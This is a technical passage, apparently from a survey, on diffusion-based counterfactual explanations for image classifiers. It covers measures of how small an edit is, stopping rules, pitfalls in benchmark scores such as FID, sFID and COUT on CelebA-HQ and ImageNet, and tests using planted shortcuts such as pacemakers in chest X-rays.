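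Boreiko and colleagues showed the three versions of 94 images to 18 machine learning researchers. The participants found the changes subtle yet understandable in 49% of cases for L1.5, 42% for L2 and 35% for L1. L1.5 and L2 introduced meaningful features of the target class about equally often (63% and 64%). The comparison has an unavoidable weakness because there is no neutral way to decide which L1 limit is as strict as a given L2 limit.

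### Distances between features

Pixel distances can also be large when an image looks almost unchanged. Moving a photograph one pixel to the side alters most of its pixel values, but a viewer would not notice. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), like the perceptual term in DiME's loss, compares images using the features of a pretrained network, patch by patch. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) recommends it as closer to human perception than pixel distances. A lower LPIPS value means the images are more alike.

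Other measures turn each whole image into a list of numbers and compute the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. SimSiam similarity takes the lists from a network trained without labels. Face similarity takes them from a face-recognition network and averages the cosines. Face verification accuracy is the share of face pairs with a cosine above 0.5, the threshold above which Jeanneret and colleagues count two faces as the same person.

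This threshold treats a cosine of 0.55 the same as one of 0.95. When Zeng and colleagues compared methods for changing the apparent age of CelebA-HQ faces, RCSB, FiRe and MaskDiME all had a face verification accuracy of 100%, but their face similarities were 0.96, 0.90 and 0.88. Both measures can also miss a change that leaves the person recognisable, such as a new pair of glasses.

Methods can rank differently depending on whether the size of the change is measured in pixels or features. Zeng and colleagues also compared methods that remove pacemakers from chest X-rays. The two-run version of FastDiME changed pixels less than DiME did (an L1 distance of 0.069 compared with 0.088) but changed features more (a SimSiam similarity of 0.881 compared with 0.902).

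### Counting attributes and concepts

For faces, counting the recognisable features that changed is often most useful. A separate network predicts CelebA's 40 attributes for both the original and the counterfactual, and the mean number of attributes changed is the average number of predictions that differ between the two. The tests of CLEAR and MaskDiME also used this metric.

Jeanneret and colleagues point out that changing fewer attributes is not always better. If a smile classifier also relies on lipstick, a method that reveals this changes two attributes and scores worse than one that changes only the smile. They therefore proposed the correlation difference. It measures how strongly each attribute correlates with the target attribute in the dataset's labels and in the method's changes, then sums the differences across attributes. If smiles and lipstick have a correlation of 0.3 in the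 labels and 0.5 in the changes, lipstick adds 0.2 to the total.

DiME changed 3.72 attributes per face on the smile task, compared with 4.63 for DiVE, an older method that edits the compressed code of an autoencoder. Their correlation differences were almost the same, at 2.30 and 2.36. This newer score also has a weakness, because it uses the dataset's correlations as the standard and a classifier may not have learned all of them. If the classifier ignores lipstick, a method that correctly leaves lipstick alone gets a worse score.

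One can also count concepts, such as the channels that guide CoLa-DCE or the objects that V-CECE inserts and deletes. This count measures sparsity, which *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also treats as a different aim from closeness. CoLa-DCE's images had a higher L1 distance than LDCE's even though fewer concepts guided the edit. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, however, lists Euclidean distance, SimSiam similarity and the number of changed attributes all under "sparsity".

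In 2025, Bender and colleagues used a score that measures how far a change is concentrated on one feature:

sparsity = 1 − (average change of the other features) / (largest change)

If the value for "smiling" changes by 0.8 and four other attributes change by 0.1 each, the score is 1 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.875. Doubling every change leaves the score the same, so it doesn't measure the size of the changes. For the 100 pixels in the earlier example, the formula gives 0.97 for edit A and 0 for edit B, the opposite of the ranking by distance.

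### Noise, guidance and penalties

Most diffusion methods control the size of the change only indirectly, through how much noise they add at the start, how strongly the classifier guides the edit, how heavily they penalise distance from the original and when they stop.

Augustin and colleagues tested how the amount of starting noise affects the result by starting DVCE a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the noising process. When they turned a Siamese cat into an Egyptian cat, the classifier's confidence in the new label was 76% with the least noise and 99% with the other two settings. When they turned a jellyfish into a sea anemone, confidence reached 99% even with the least noise. They chose the halfway point for all images, so some photographs probably changed more than necessary.

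Stronger guidance moves the image further towards the target class, while the distance penalty keeps it close to the original. The result depends on the type of penalty as well as its weight. Suppose guidance alone would change a pixel at the mouth by 0.5 and one on the cheek by 0.05. In a simple model, an L1 penalty reduces every change by the same amount, stopping at zero. If this amount is 0.1, the changes become 0.4 and 0. A squared L2 penalty shrinks all changes in proportion, for example to 0.4 and 0.04, so the cheek still changes slightly. Augustin and colleagues chose the L1 distance for DVCE because it produces sparse changes. They tried weights from 0.05 to 0.25 and settled on 0.15 after looking at the images.

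### When to stop

FiRe stops updating the image as soon as the target class has a probability of at least 0.85. Zeng and colleagues tested this rule on CelebA-HQ smiles by switching it off and leaving the rest of the method unchanged:

| Version | FID | Flip rate | Attributes changed | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without early stopping | 3.47 | 99.9% | 1.42 | 0.91 |
| With early stopping | 1.98 | 99.9% | 1.22 | 0.93 |

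The extra updates changed more of the face without flipping any more labels. But stopping early weakened the shift in the classifier's output, lowering the score from 0.66 to 0.62.

The improvement is larger than expected from FiRe's step-size formula. The step falls to zero once the probability reaches 0.85, so later updates should hardly matter. But FiRe also recomputes its mask at every update, and a shifted mask could hide part of the smile, lower the probability again and restart the guidance.

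A threshold of 0.85 also means that FiRe does not search for the smallest change that flips the label, since with two classes the label flips at 0.5. A lower threshold would allow smaller edits, but the images would lie closer to the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance could reverse the label.

Early stopping did not help DiME. Jeanneret and colleagues tested a version that ended the guidance as soon as the clean picture had the target label. This raised the average L1 distance from 0.0430 to 0.0467 and lowered the average probability of the target class from about 92% to 65%. DiME's guidance includes the terms that keep the face close to the original, so when it ends early, the diffusion model finishes the still-noisy image without them.

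Zeng and colleagues also varied FiRe's fixed noise level, on a scale where 0 is the photograph and 1 is pure noise:

| Noise level | FID | Flip rate | Attributes changed | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.37 | 87.3% | 3.16 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 1.98 | 99.9% | 1.22 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 8.14 | 99.9% | 1.78 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 12.6 | 99.9% | 2.20 | 0.87 |

Above 0.4, the images became less realistic and more attributes changed, while the flip rate stayed the same. Zeng and colleagues write that a low noise level preserves the input but allows too little editing. The low flip rate at 0.2 fits this, but surprisingly, the faces were also less similar to the originals than at 0.4, and more than twice as many attributes changed. Perhaps the generator corrects less when there is little noise, so the repeated changes driven by the classifier build up as artefacts.

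The maximum number of updates also affects the result. With a limit of 5 instead of 15, FiRe flipped 92.4% of the labels and changed 1.41 attributes per face. Fewer updates did not mean smaller changes, probably because FiRe's guidance grows in proportion to the share of the allowed updates already used, and so grows faster when the limit is 5. Raising the limit to 20 brought no further benefit, and more than 99% of the successful edits stopped within 10 updates.

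### The objection to smallest changes

All these settings assume that a smaller change makes a better explanation. Bender and colleagues disputed this in 2025. Their argument has four steps:

1. A classifier's output varies irregularly in places, even between realistic images.
2. A search for the smallest change crosses the decision boundary wherever it is nearest, which may be at one of these irregularities.
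3. Even without an irregularity, the smallest change may combine faint changes to several unrelated features.
4. A person learns more from one clear change to one feature.

They conclude that a method should change only a few meaningful features, and that this matters more than keeping the total change small. Their example is a face that the classifier scores almost equally as "smiling" and "serious". Faint changes to a combination of pixels would be enough to change the label, but a decisive change to only the mouth would be easier to understand.

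For example, an irregularity might occur as an edit raises the corners of the mouth. The label switches to "smiling" at a change of 0.02, returns to "not smiling" at 0.03 and becomes "smiling" for good at 0.3. The smallest change that flips the label is 0.02, but we learn much more about how the classifier treats mouths from the switch at 0.3. This part of the objection is convincing, but a method could still keep changes small by looking for the smallest change after which the new label stays the same when the edit continues a little further.

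Whether the smallest change is a faint mixture of features depends on how distance is measured. Suppose ten features affect the score equally, and changing any one of them by 1 flips the label. Changing all ten by 0.1 has the same effect. The L2 distance is 1 for the single change and √(10 × 0.1²) = 0.32 for the mixture, so minimising L2 favours the mixture. The L1 distance is 1 in both cases, and if one feature has slightly more influence than the others, changing only that feature gives the smallest L1 distance. The argument is therefore strong against L2 distances and weaker against an L1 distance measured over features. A small L1 distance over pixels does not ensure that the change is confined to one feature, since a few scattered pixels need not form a feature.

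Some evidence suggests that people don't think of counterfactuals as minimal. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) gave 42 people a simple drawing tool and handwritten digits that a classifier had misread. They asked the participants to edit each digit to help the program recognise it, and told one group to make the smallest possible changes. Five more people did the same with doodles. Compared with four algorithms, people made larger, meaningful edits that brought the image closer to a typical example of the correct class. This shows which corrections seem natural to people, but not that such images reveal more about the classifier, because someone who redraws a 5 is relying on their own idea of a 5.

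Larger changes aren't automatically clearer either. Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with the L1.5 method of Boreiko and colleagues and with Blended Diffusion, an image editor they adapted for counterfactuals:

| Method | L1 distance | LPIPS | Rated meaningful | Rated subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1.5 method | 5,139 | 0.20 | 48.4% | 50.6% |
| DVCE | 12,799 | 0.35 | 62.0% | 45.0% |
| Blended Diffusion | 35,678 | 0.58 | 38.7% | 31.0% |

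DVCE, whose distances were in the middle, received the best ratings for meaningful features. The methods differ in more than the size of their changes, so the table can't show which size is best. It does show that neither the smallest nor the largest distance guarantees a meaningful image.

In 2026, Bender and colleagues took the objection further. They reported no pixel distances, LPIPS or face similarity, arguing that proximity "rewards the wrong thing". An edit that spreads many tiny changes over an image scores well but gives the user no useful information. Fixed step sizes had barely changed some images and made others unrealistic. Their new version of DiDAE instead moves one feature to its lowest or highest value in a set of validation images, whichever favours the target class. For example, if the feature's value ranges from −3 to 4 in those images and is 1 in the current photograph,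 DiDAE sets it to −3 or 4.

These decisive edits often fail to flip the label. One of the classifiers relied on both hair colour and sex to recognise blond hair, so changing only one left the other as evidence for the original class, and the outcome was close to chance. For a classifier like this, there may be no single change that explains the decision.

### Why some limit remains necessary

Bender and colleagues accepted in 2025 that a very large change also explains little, because the viewer can't tell relevant features from irrelevant ones. If two faces differ in ten features, any of 1,023 combinations of one or more of those features might account for the new label. Their method, SCE, penalises the L1 distance and restores unchanged regions after every step.

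With a looser limit, an edit can change much more than the intended feature. The 2026 version of DiDAE identified railway tracks as a feature that a classifier used to recognise freight cars, but Bender and colleagues report that its edits often rearranged the whole scene instead of adding rails. Changing one component of the image's description had changed many things in the picture. A viewer who saw one of these image pairs without being told the feature would have trouble identifying it as tracks.

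The objection therefore applies to pixel distance as the main goal, but not to limiting the change. Restricting the number of features changed also limits it, but does not settle how far the one chosen feature should move. Moving it only as far as necessary is more informative. If an income of £45,000 would have secured a loan, £100,000 would have too, but the applicant learns less from the larger figure. Similarly, a broad grin can show that a classifier responds to mouths, but the slightest smile that changes its decision also shows how much of a smile is needed.

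A series of images can show both. The method would choose one feature, strengthen it gradually and mark where the label changes and stays changed. Boreiko and colleagues similarly recommend letting users of their method vary the permitted distance and watch the changes develop.

### What to report

Anyone who calls a counterfactual "minimal" should name the measure and its units. In the 100-pixel example, Edit B has a total L1 distance of 1.5, or an average of 0.015 per pixel, and both figures double if pixel values are scaled from −1 to 1. For LPIPS and the similarity scores, the description should also name the network that supplies the features.

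Researchers should report the average size of the change together with the flip rate, which is the share of images whose label changed. *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that averaging only over successful counterfactuals favours methods with fewer successes, because difficult cases tend to need larger changes. For example, 97.3% of the original DiVE's smile edits still showed the same person, but Jeanneret and colleagues found that it had flipped only 44.6% of the labels. When they let it run longer, it flipped 92.0%, and the share showing the same person fell to 73.4%. Comparing methods only on the photographs that all of them flipped would avoid this problem.

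Readers also need to know the probability at which the method stopped, since an image that just passes 0.5 can be closer to the original than one that has to reach 0.85. The distance that the generator causes without guidance is also useful. In Jeanneret and colleagues' tests, noising and denoising a face without guidance gave an average L1 distance of 0.0492 in the few cases where this changed the label. DiME's finished counterfactuals averaged 0.0430, so much of their distance from the originals may have nothing to do with the smile.

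These searches can only find the smallest change among those they try. A simple way to check whether a smaller one would work is to undo parts of the finished edit, as Farid and colleagues did with LDCE's images. For example, if an edit added earrings and the classifier still gives the new label after they are removed, the earrings were unnecessary and the counterfactual was not minimal.

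## Reading the benchmark scores

Most papers on counterfactual images compare their method with earlier ones in a table of five to eight scores. Some scores, such as face similarity, measure the size of the change. The others are supposed to measure validity and realism, and several of them are easy to misread.

### The usual tests

Most of the tests follow the protocol that Jeanneret and colleagues used for ACE:

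| Images | Size in pixels | Change | Explained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | 128 × 128 | smile, age | DenseNet121 |
| CelebA-HQ faces | 256 × 256 | smile, age | DenseNet121 |
| Driving scenes | 512 × 256 | "forward" or "slow down" | DenseNet121 |
| ImageNet | 256 × 256 | sorrel horse and zebra, cougar and cheetah, Persian and Egyptian cat | ResNet-50 |

Each test runs in both directions, so a method must remove smiles as well as add them. Jeanneret and colleagues took their face and driving classifiers from earlier papers so that scores from different papers would refer to the same networks.

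For each pair of ImageNet classes, Sobieski and colleagues use all the training photographs that the classifier labels correctly, about 2,000 per pair. The classifier and RCSB's generator were both trained on these photographs, so results on new ones could be worse.

### Flip rate and COUT

A new label counts towards the flip rate only if it is the target class. On ImageNet, the target has to score higher than 999 other classes, so an edit that changes the label from sorrel to camel fails unless camel was the target. On faces, there is only one other class, so any change of label counts. Recent methods all flip the smile label in about 99% of images, and the difference between 99.4% and 99.9% is five images in a thousand.

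The flip rate treats a target probability of 51% the same as one of 99%. COUT, short for counterfactual transition, also takes the probabilities into account:

1. Rank the pixels by how much the counterfactual changed them.
2. Copy them into the original photograph in that order, in M steps.
3. After each step, record the classifier's probabilities for the target class and the original class.
4. Compute the area under each of the two curves and subtract:

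COUT = area(target class) − area(original class)

area(k) = (1/M) · Σ ½ · (pₖ at step m + pₖ at step m + 1)

Sobieski and colleagues print a minus sign between the two probabilities in the second formula. This must be a misprint, because a minus sign would make the intermediate steps cancel out.

Suppose the probability of "smiling" is 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 over four steps. The area under the curve is 0.70, the area for "not smiling" is 0.30, and COUT is the difference, 0.40. If the probabilities are instead 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the finished image still gets a probability of 0.9, but COUT is −0.40. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when a few strongly changed pixels account for the new label.

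COUT is also higher for edits that go further than necessary. FiRe stops editing once the target class reaches a probability of 0.85. Even if the first few pixels produced the whole effect, an image at exactly that probability would score only about 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. FiRe's COUT of 0.62 on CelebA-HQ smiles is therefore not far from the most its stopping rule allows. In Guo and colleagues' tests of MaskDiME, a version without a mask had the highest COUT, 0.96, but left visible artefacts.

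### Correlation difference

To compute the correlation difference, Jeanneret and colleagues use the same network that counts changed attributes. For each successful counterfactual, it records whether an attribute has appeared (+1), disappeared (−1) or stayed the same (0). The score compares two correlations between each attribute a and the target attribute, one in the dataset's labels and one in these changes:

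correlation difference = Σ | c(a) in the labels − c(a) in the changes |

Masks tend to worsen this score because they stop an edit from also changing the features that usually accompany a smile. On CelebA-HQ smiles, two methods without masks, LDCE (1.68) and DiME (1.82), have the best values, and two with fixed masks, RCSB (3.22) and ECED (5.08), have the worst. Guo and colleagues suspect that the mask is why MaskDiME scores slightly worse than DiME and ACE.

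### What FID measures here

FID passes both sets of images through Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, and compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the resulting features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

For a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. With means of 2.0 and 2.3 and standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.8, FID is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13.

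Researchers who build image generators use FID to compare generated images with real ones. In research on counterfactuals, the real images are usually the same photographs that the method edited. If the method returned them all unchanged, the FID would be exactly 0. A low FID can therefore mean either that the edits look real or that the method hardly changed the photographs. A mask improves the score almost automatically because it leaves most pixels unchanged. Jeanneret and colleagues pointed out this bias in 2023, and Guo and colleagues list it among the limitations of their own evaluation.

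Sobieski and colleagues' experiment with random masks shows how strong the effect can be:

| Task | FID, region chosen by attribution (10% of the image) | FID, random mask (10–20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel horse | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| Cheetah and cougar | 17.2 | 9.0 |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 23.0 | 12.4 |

The random masks covered more of the image and were chosen without using the classifier, yet FID was better with them in all three tasks. Sobieski and colleagues explain that random masks often miss the pixels that most affect the classifier's output, so RCSB may leave much of the masked area unchanged. The guidance was also weaker with the random masks, which probably improved FID too. A good FID therefore doesn't show that a method edited the right place.

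Because FID falls when less changes, some researchers treat it as a measure of minimality. *CounterFlow* (2026), which presents a method for small images of digits and objects, reports one FID to the source images and another to real images of the target class, and interprets an improvement in both as a sign of near-minimal change. Separating the two clearly helps, since untouched images would have a perfect source FID but a poor target FID. But FID compares whole sets of images, not each image with its edited version. If a method turned Anna's photograph into Ben's and Ben's into Anna's, the source FID would still be 0, although neither change was small.

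Because FID depends on the number of images, it can also distort comparisons. Sobieski and colleagues compared RCSB with an adapted version of RePaint, which was so slow that they generated only about 400 images per task with it, versus about 2,000 with RCSB. This difference may explain part of RePaint's high FID of 63.8 on zebras.

### Three scores called sFID

Many tables also include an "sFID", but the papers describe three different calculations under this name:

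- **Split halves.** Jeanneret and colleagues divide the photographs into two halves, edit one half and compute its FID to the other. They repeat this ten times and take the average. Guo and colleagues describe the same procedure for MaskDiME.
- **Spatial features.** For sFID, the paper on CLEAR by Zeng and colleagues cites *Generating Images with Sparse Representations* (2021), where the "s" stands for "spatial". *No Other Representation Component Is Needed* (2025) defines this version as FID computed on intermediate Inception features that still record positions in the image.
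- **Sliding windows.** Oueslati and colleagues describe C-VCE's sFID as a comparison of local windows, but also mention splitting the samples into subsets.

CLEAR's sFID is probably the split-half version despite the citation. Zeng and colleagues list it next to split-half scores from earlier papers, and their FiRe paper credits the measure to ACE. The scores also support this reading, since sFID exceeds FID by similar amounts on CelebA-HQ smiles: 15.2 points for CLEAR, 15.9 for FiRe and 15.6 for MaskDiME. However, C-VCE's sFID of 11.42 on CelebA can't be compared with DiME's 4.89.

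With split halves, no edited image is compared with its own original. Unedited photographs would still score well, because they look like real photographs. Their score would be above 0, though, because two random halves of a dataset differ slightly. This difference probably accounts for most of the 15 to 16 points. A paper could make its sFID much easier to interpret by also reporting the value for the unedited photographs.

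### Results up to October 2026

These are the results for smiles on CelebA-HQ, as Zeng and colleagues report them in their papers on CLEAR and FiRe. Lower is better in the first four columns of numbers and higher in the last two:

| Method | FID | sFID | Attributes changed | Correlation difference | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 2.63 | 1.82 | 0.65 | 97.0% |
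| LDCE (text version) | 13.6 | 25.8 | 2.44 | 1.68 | 0.34 | not given |
| ECED | 7.56 | 24.9 | 1.32 | 5.08 | 0.84 | not given |
| ACE (L1) | 3.21 | 20.2 | 1.56 | 2.61 | 0.55 | 95.0% |
| RCSB | 3.04 | 20.0 | 1.22 | 3.22 | 0.83 | 98.9% |
| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 18.1 | 1.41 | 2.67 | 0.69 | 99.4% |
| CLEAR | 2.18 | 17.4 | 1.30 | 2.28 | 0.65 | 99.6% |
| FiRe | 1.98 | 17.9 | 1.22 | 2.58 | 0.62 | 99.9% |

FiRe has the best FID and flip rate, CLEAR the best sFID, ECED the best COUT and LDCE the best correlation difference. DiME has the worst FID but the second-best correlation difference, and its COUT equals CLEAR's. The newer methods improve on DiME in one respect, because they change about half as many attributes and still flip more labels. The order of the last three rows depends on FID differences of half a point or less, and none of these papers gives a margin of error for them.

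ImageNet gives a different picture. For changes between sorrel horses and zebras, the scores are:

| Method | FID | SimSiam similarity | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 222.9 | 0.19 | −0.31 | 0.0% |
| ACE (L1) | 84.5 | 0.92 | −0.45 | 47.0% |
| DVCE | 33.1 | 0.62 | −0.21 | 57.8% |
| MaskDiME | 32.5 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 99.7% |
| CLEAR | 24.3 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 99.9% |
| RCSB, 30% region | 13.0 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 99.7% |
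| RCSB, 10% region | 8.0 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 94.7% |

With a 30% region, RCSB flips as many labels as MaskDiME and almost as many as CLEAR, and its FID is still far lower. Later papers quote only its 10% version, which produces more realistic images than CLEAR but flips about 5% fewer labels, so RCSB appears to trade flips for realism. CLEAR's advantage is that its images stay closer to the originals by SimSiam similarity. FID alone is also not enough to compare DVCE with MaskDiME, because their scores are similar but DVCE fails on 42% of the photographs.

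The face and ImageNet benchmarks test different abilities. A method that makes only small changes can do well on smiles but not on turning horses into zebras, which requires adding stripes over most of the body. ACE, for instance, flips the classifier's decision for almost every smile but for only half of the horses and zebras. On the driving scenes, it has the best FID (1.02, compared with 3.19 for MaskDiME) and flips 99.9% of the decisions. Zeng and colleagues tested FiRe on faces and chest X-rays but not on ImageNet, so its lead on smiles is weak evidence of how well it would do on zebras.

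### Copied figures and uneven tuning

Most of the numbers in these tables come from earlier papers, so errors and differences in method carry over too. For example, recent tables give ACE's flip rate on CelebA-HQ as exactly 95.0% for both smiles and age, with both the L1 and the L2 distance. Jeanneret and colleagues had written that all their versions succeeded in at least 95% of cases. It looks as if someone later entered this lower limit as a measurement in all four cases.

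DiME's ImageNet result is also puzzling because it combines a flip rate of 0.0% with an FID of 222.9. Jeanneret and colleagues computed FID only on successful counterfactuals, but at that flip rate there would be none, so the FID must include failures. Guo and colleagues attribute these figures to Sobieski and colleagues, whose 2024 preprint has no row for DiME in its main comparison. The figures may come from a later version.

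The settings matter at least as much. DiME flipped only 41% of the labels on CelebA-HQ with its original settings, but 97% after Jeanneret and colleagues strengthened its guidance for their comparison with ACE. The 0% on ImageNet may similarly reflect poor settings more than a limit of the method. Researchers also tune their own methods for each test. MaskDiME uses a different guidance strength for almost every dataset, and CLEAR and FiRe use different mask sizes for different tasks.

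Sobieski and colleagues could not fully reproduce DVCE's test procedure, so they adapted the method to their own procedure and tuned it on part of the zebra task. Its flip rate on that task was still only 57.8%, compared with at least 98.5% on the other two pairs. Adapting DVCE was fairer than copying an incompatible number, but the result applies to their adaptation rather than the original. For the chest X-rays, Zeng and colleagues reran every competing method with the same classifier and images, which makes the comparison more trustworthy but limits it to fewer methods. Ideally, every method would also get the same number of trial runs on a separate set of images.

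### When the classifier grades its own counterfactuals

In most of these tests, the classifier being explained both guides the edit and determines whether it succeeded. An adversarial attack would therefore also get a high flip rate, so Bender and colleagues report the flip rate alongside a separate check for adversarial changes. For ACE, they measured a flip rate of 99.0% on smiles and a score of 98.0 out of 100 on the check. On blond hair, the figures were 51.0% and 80.4.

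No score in the tables tests whether a counterfactual shows the features that the classifier really uses. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that photographs come without a known correct explanation, so researchers need artificial tests to check this. What one can do with the usual scores is ask how a plain adversarial example would perform:

| Score | Likely result for an adversarial example |
|---|---|
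| Flip rate | Close to 100% |
| FID | Close to 0 |
| sFID (split halves) | About the same as for unedited photographs |
| Face or SimSiam similarity | Close to 1 |
| Attributes changed | Close to 0, if the pattern does not also fool the second network |
| Correlation difference | Poor, or impossible to compute because no attribute changes |
| COUT | Anything from about 0 to a high value, depending on the strength of the pattern |

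The last row follows from how COUT adds up the probabilities. Suppose a faint pattern covers the whole image, and each pixel contributes equally to the classifier's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities. If the pattern raises the log-odds from −2 to 2, COUT is 0. If it raises them from −2 to 18, the label flips after a tenth of the pixels have changed, and COUT is about 0.79, which would be the third-best value for smiles in the table.

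An adversarial example would thus beat every method in the tables on FID and could match the best on flip rate. The number of attributes changed can reveal it, but only to readers who know that lower is not always better. Jeanneret and colleagues define the count to include the target attribute, so a successful age edit should change at least one. ECED's average for age on CelebA-HQ is 0.84. If the count follows that definition, the second network detected no change in any attribute, even age, in at least 16% of the images. These edits may be adversarial, or they may be real but too slight to cross the second network's boundary between young and old, which differs from the classifier's. Zeng and colleagues, however, describe the measure as counting only non-target attributes, in which case 0.84 would be unremarkable.

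## Testing explanations on known faults and with people

Researchers can test whether an explanation shows what a classifier uses by training the classifier on deliberately flawed data, so that it learns a known shortcut, and checking whether the explanation reveals that shortcut. But a correct explanation is of little use if people misread it, and only a study with participants can show whether they do.

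### Adding and removing pacemakers

Many patients with an enlarged heart have a pacemaker, which is easy to spot on a chest X-ray. A classifier trained to detect enlarged hearts may therefore learn to detect pacemakers instead. Weng and colleagues designed FastDiME partly to find such faults. They change only the pacemaker in an X-ray and measure the effect on the classifier's diagnosis. Comparing the classifier's accuracy on patients with and without pacemakers would not isolate the pacemaker's effect, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

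This reverses the usual procedure, in which the edit changes the diagnosis and the viewer has to work out which change in the picture was responsible. Here, a separate classifier that recognises pacemakers guides the edit, and the diagnostic classifier receives only the finished image. The result is a number, so nobody has to interpret the picture.

To check that the number means something, Weng and colleagues trained diagnostic classifiers on three sets of X-rays. Among the patients with an enlarged heart, 100%, 75% or 50% had a pacemaker. The 50% set was balanced, so a pacemaker gave no clue to the diagnosis. They then took a balanced test set, removed the pacemaker from every X-ray that showed one, added one to every X-ray that didn't, and recorded how the predicted probability of an enlarged heart changed:

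| Pacemakers among training patients with an enlarged heart | AUROC, test data like the training data | AUROC, balanced test data | Average size of the change | Change after removing a pacemaker | Change after adding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. (Weng and colleagues print the last two columns with the signs reversed.)

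The most biased classifier was almost perfect on data like its own training set but close to chance on balanced data. Removing a pacemaker from an image lowered the probability it assigned to an enlarged heart by 0.40 on average. For the classifier trained on balanced data, the signed changes were close to zero, as they should be.

The average size of the change is still 0.12 for that classifier. Although pacemakers had been no help in training, the edits moved individual predictions up and down, probably because the edits also altered other parts of the X-ray. Much of the 0.15 in the middle row may have the same cause. Someone with one suspect classifier and no balanced one for comparison would learn more from the signed changes than from their average size.

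Weng and colleagues repeated the test with chest drains as a shortcut for a collapsed lung, ruler marks as a shortcut for malignant skin lesions and smiles as a shortcut for age. In all three cases, the classifier with the most biased training changed its predictions the most. But the size of the effect also depends on how well the edit works. On average, the edits changed the guiding classifier's output by 0.76 for pacemakers but by only 0.22 for chest drains. Many drains probably remained visible, so the lung classifier may depend on them more than its average change of 0.13 suggests.

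A generator can also remove signs of disease along with the pacemaker if the two usually occur together in its training data. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the guiding classifier only on X-rays of patients with the disease and used FastDiME's mask to keep the edit small. They argue that training an unbiased classifier is often easier for a shortcut than for a disease, because shortcuts are easy to recognise.

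To use the method, someone must first suspect that pacemakers affect the classifier and label examples of them. The method can measure a suspected fault, but it does not test whether a counterfactual explanation would reveal an unsuspected one. Zeng and colleagues' tests of FiRe include pacemaker removal only as another editing task.

### How SCE searches for several reasons

Bender and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the researchers know the fault but the explanation method doesn't. Their own method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), follows three requirements that Swartout and Moore set out in 1993 for explaining expert systems. An explanation should describe the system correctly (fidelity), people should be able to take it in (understandability), and it should contain enough information to act on (sufficiency). SCE works as follows:

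1. Train a smoothed copy of the explained classifier.
2. Add noise to the current image, denoise it with a diffusion model, and carry the copy's gradient back through the denoising steps, as ACE does.
3. Move the image one step along this gradient, away from its original class.
4. Undo whatever repeats a change from an earlier counterfactual of the same photograph.
5. Restore the regions that have hardly changed.
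6. Ask the original classifier for its answer, and return to step 2 until the label has changed.
7. Start again from the photograph to find the next counterfactual.

Smoothing is meant to stop the search from reacting to small irregularities in the classifier's score. Suppose the search tries to lower the score for "smiling", and the slopes at five neighbouring points along an edit are −1, −1, 3, −1 and −1. A search that follows the slope stops at the third point, because going further would raise the score. The average slope is −0.2, so a search on a smoothed score would continue.

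Because averaging the gradient around every image would take too long, Bender and colleagues train a second network to match the classifier's predictions on altered images, including adversarial examples and blends of two photographs. They build this network with activation functions that make its output vary more smoothly.

SCE takes the direction of its edits from a copy of the classifier being explained, much as DVCE uses gradients from a separate robust classifier. The copy is at least trained on the original classifier's predictions, which also determine when the search stops. But if the copy fails to reproduce one of the original's behaviours, nothing steers the search towards that behaviour.

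Step 4 is the "lock". Bender and colleagues give the example of a classifier that responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first counterfactual removes the bow tie, the lock keeps the bow tie in place during the next search, which must then change the hat or the background. DiME and ACE can also produce several counterfactuals, but only by repeating the search with different random noise, which may produce the same change every time.

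Bender and colleagues measure the difference between two counterfactuals of one photograph as

diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂)

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ list how much each known attribute changed. If one edit changes only the hat and the other only the background, the lists might be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and diversity is 1. Two identical edits have a diversity of 0. SCE finally groups similar changes from the whole dataset and shows those from the group with the largest average change first. In the experiments it produced one or two counterfactuals per photograph.

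On CelebA smiles, SCE's diversity was 73%, compared with 42% for DiME and 19% for ACE. For one smiling face, SCE found two ways to change the label. One covered the smile with heavy make-up, and the other drew a black outline around the face and left the smile unchanged.

### Planting a fault and repairing it

Bender and colleagues planted shortcuts in three kinds of images:

- **Squares.** Each image shows a square on a plain background. The correct label depends on whether the square is bright, but in the training images the background is usually bright as well. The background covers more pixels, and the classifier learns to use it.
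- **Faces with a tag.** A small mark like a copyright notice appears in the corner of CelebA photographs, mostly on smiling faces.
- **Tissue samples.** All the malignant samples in the training data come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another, so the classifier can go by the look of each hospital's images.

They then used each method's counterfactuals to repair the classifier. A simulated user who knows the correct rule inspects the counterfactuals and proposes corrections to the training data. For example, if the tag has disappeared but the person is still smiling, the right label is "smiling", whatever the classifier predicts. Retraining on such images should teach the classifier to ignore the tag.

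The test data for the repaired classifier do not contain the planted correlation. Bender and colleagues report the share of errors that the repair removed, not the accuracies before and after:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (error rate before)

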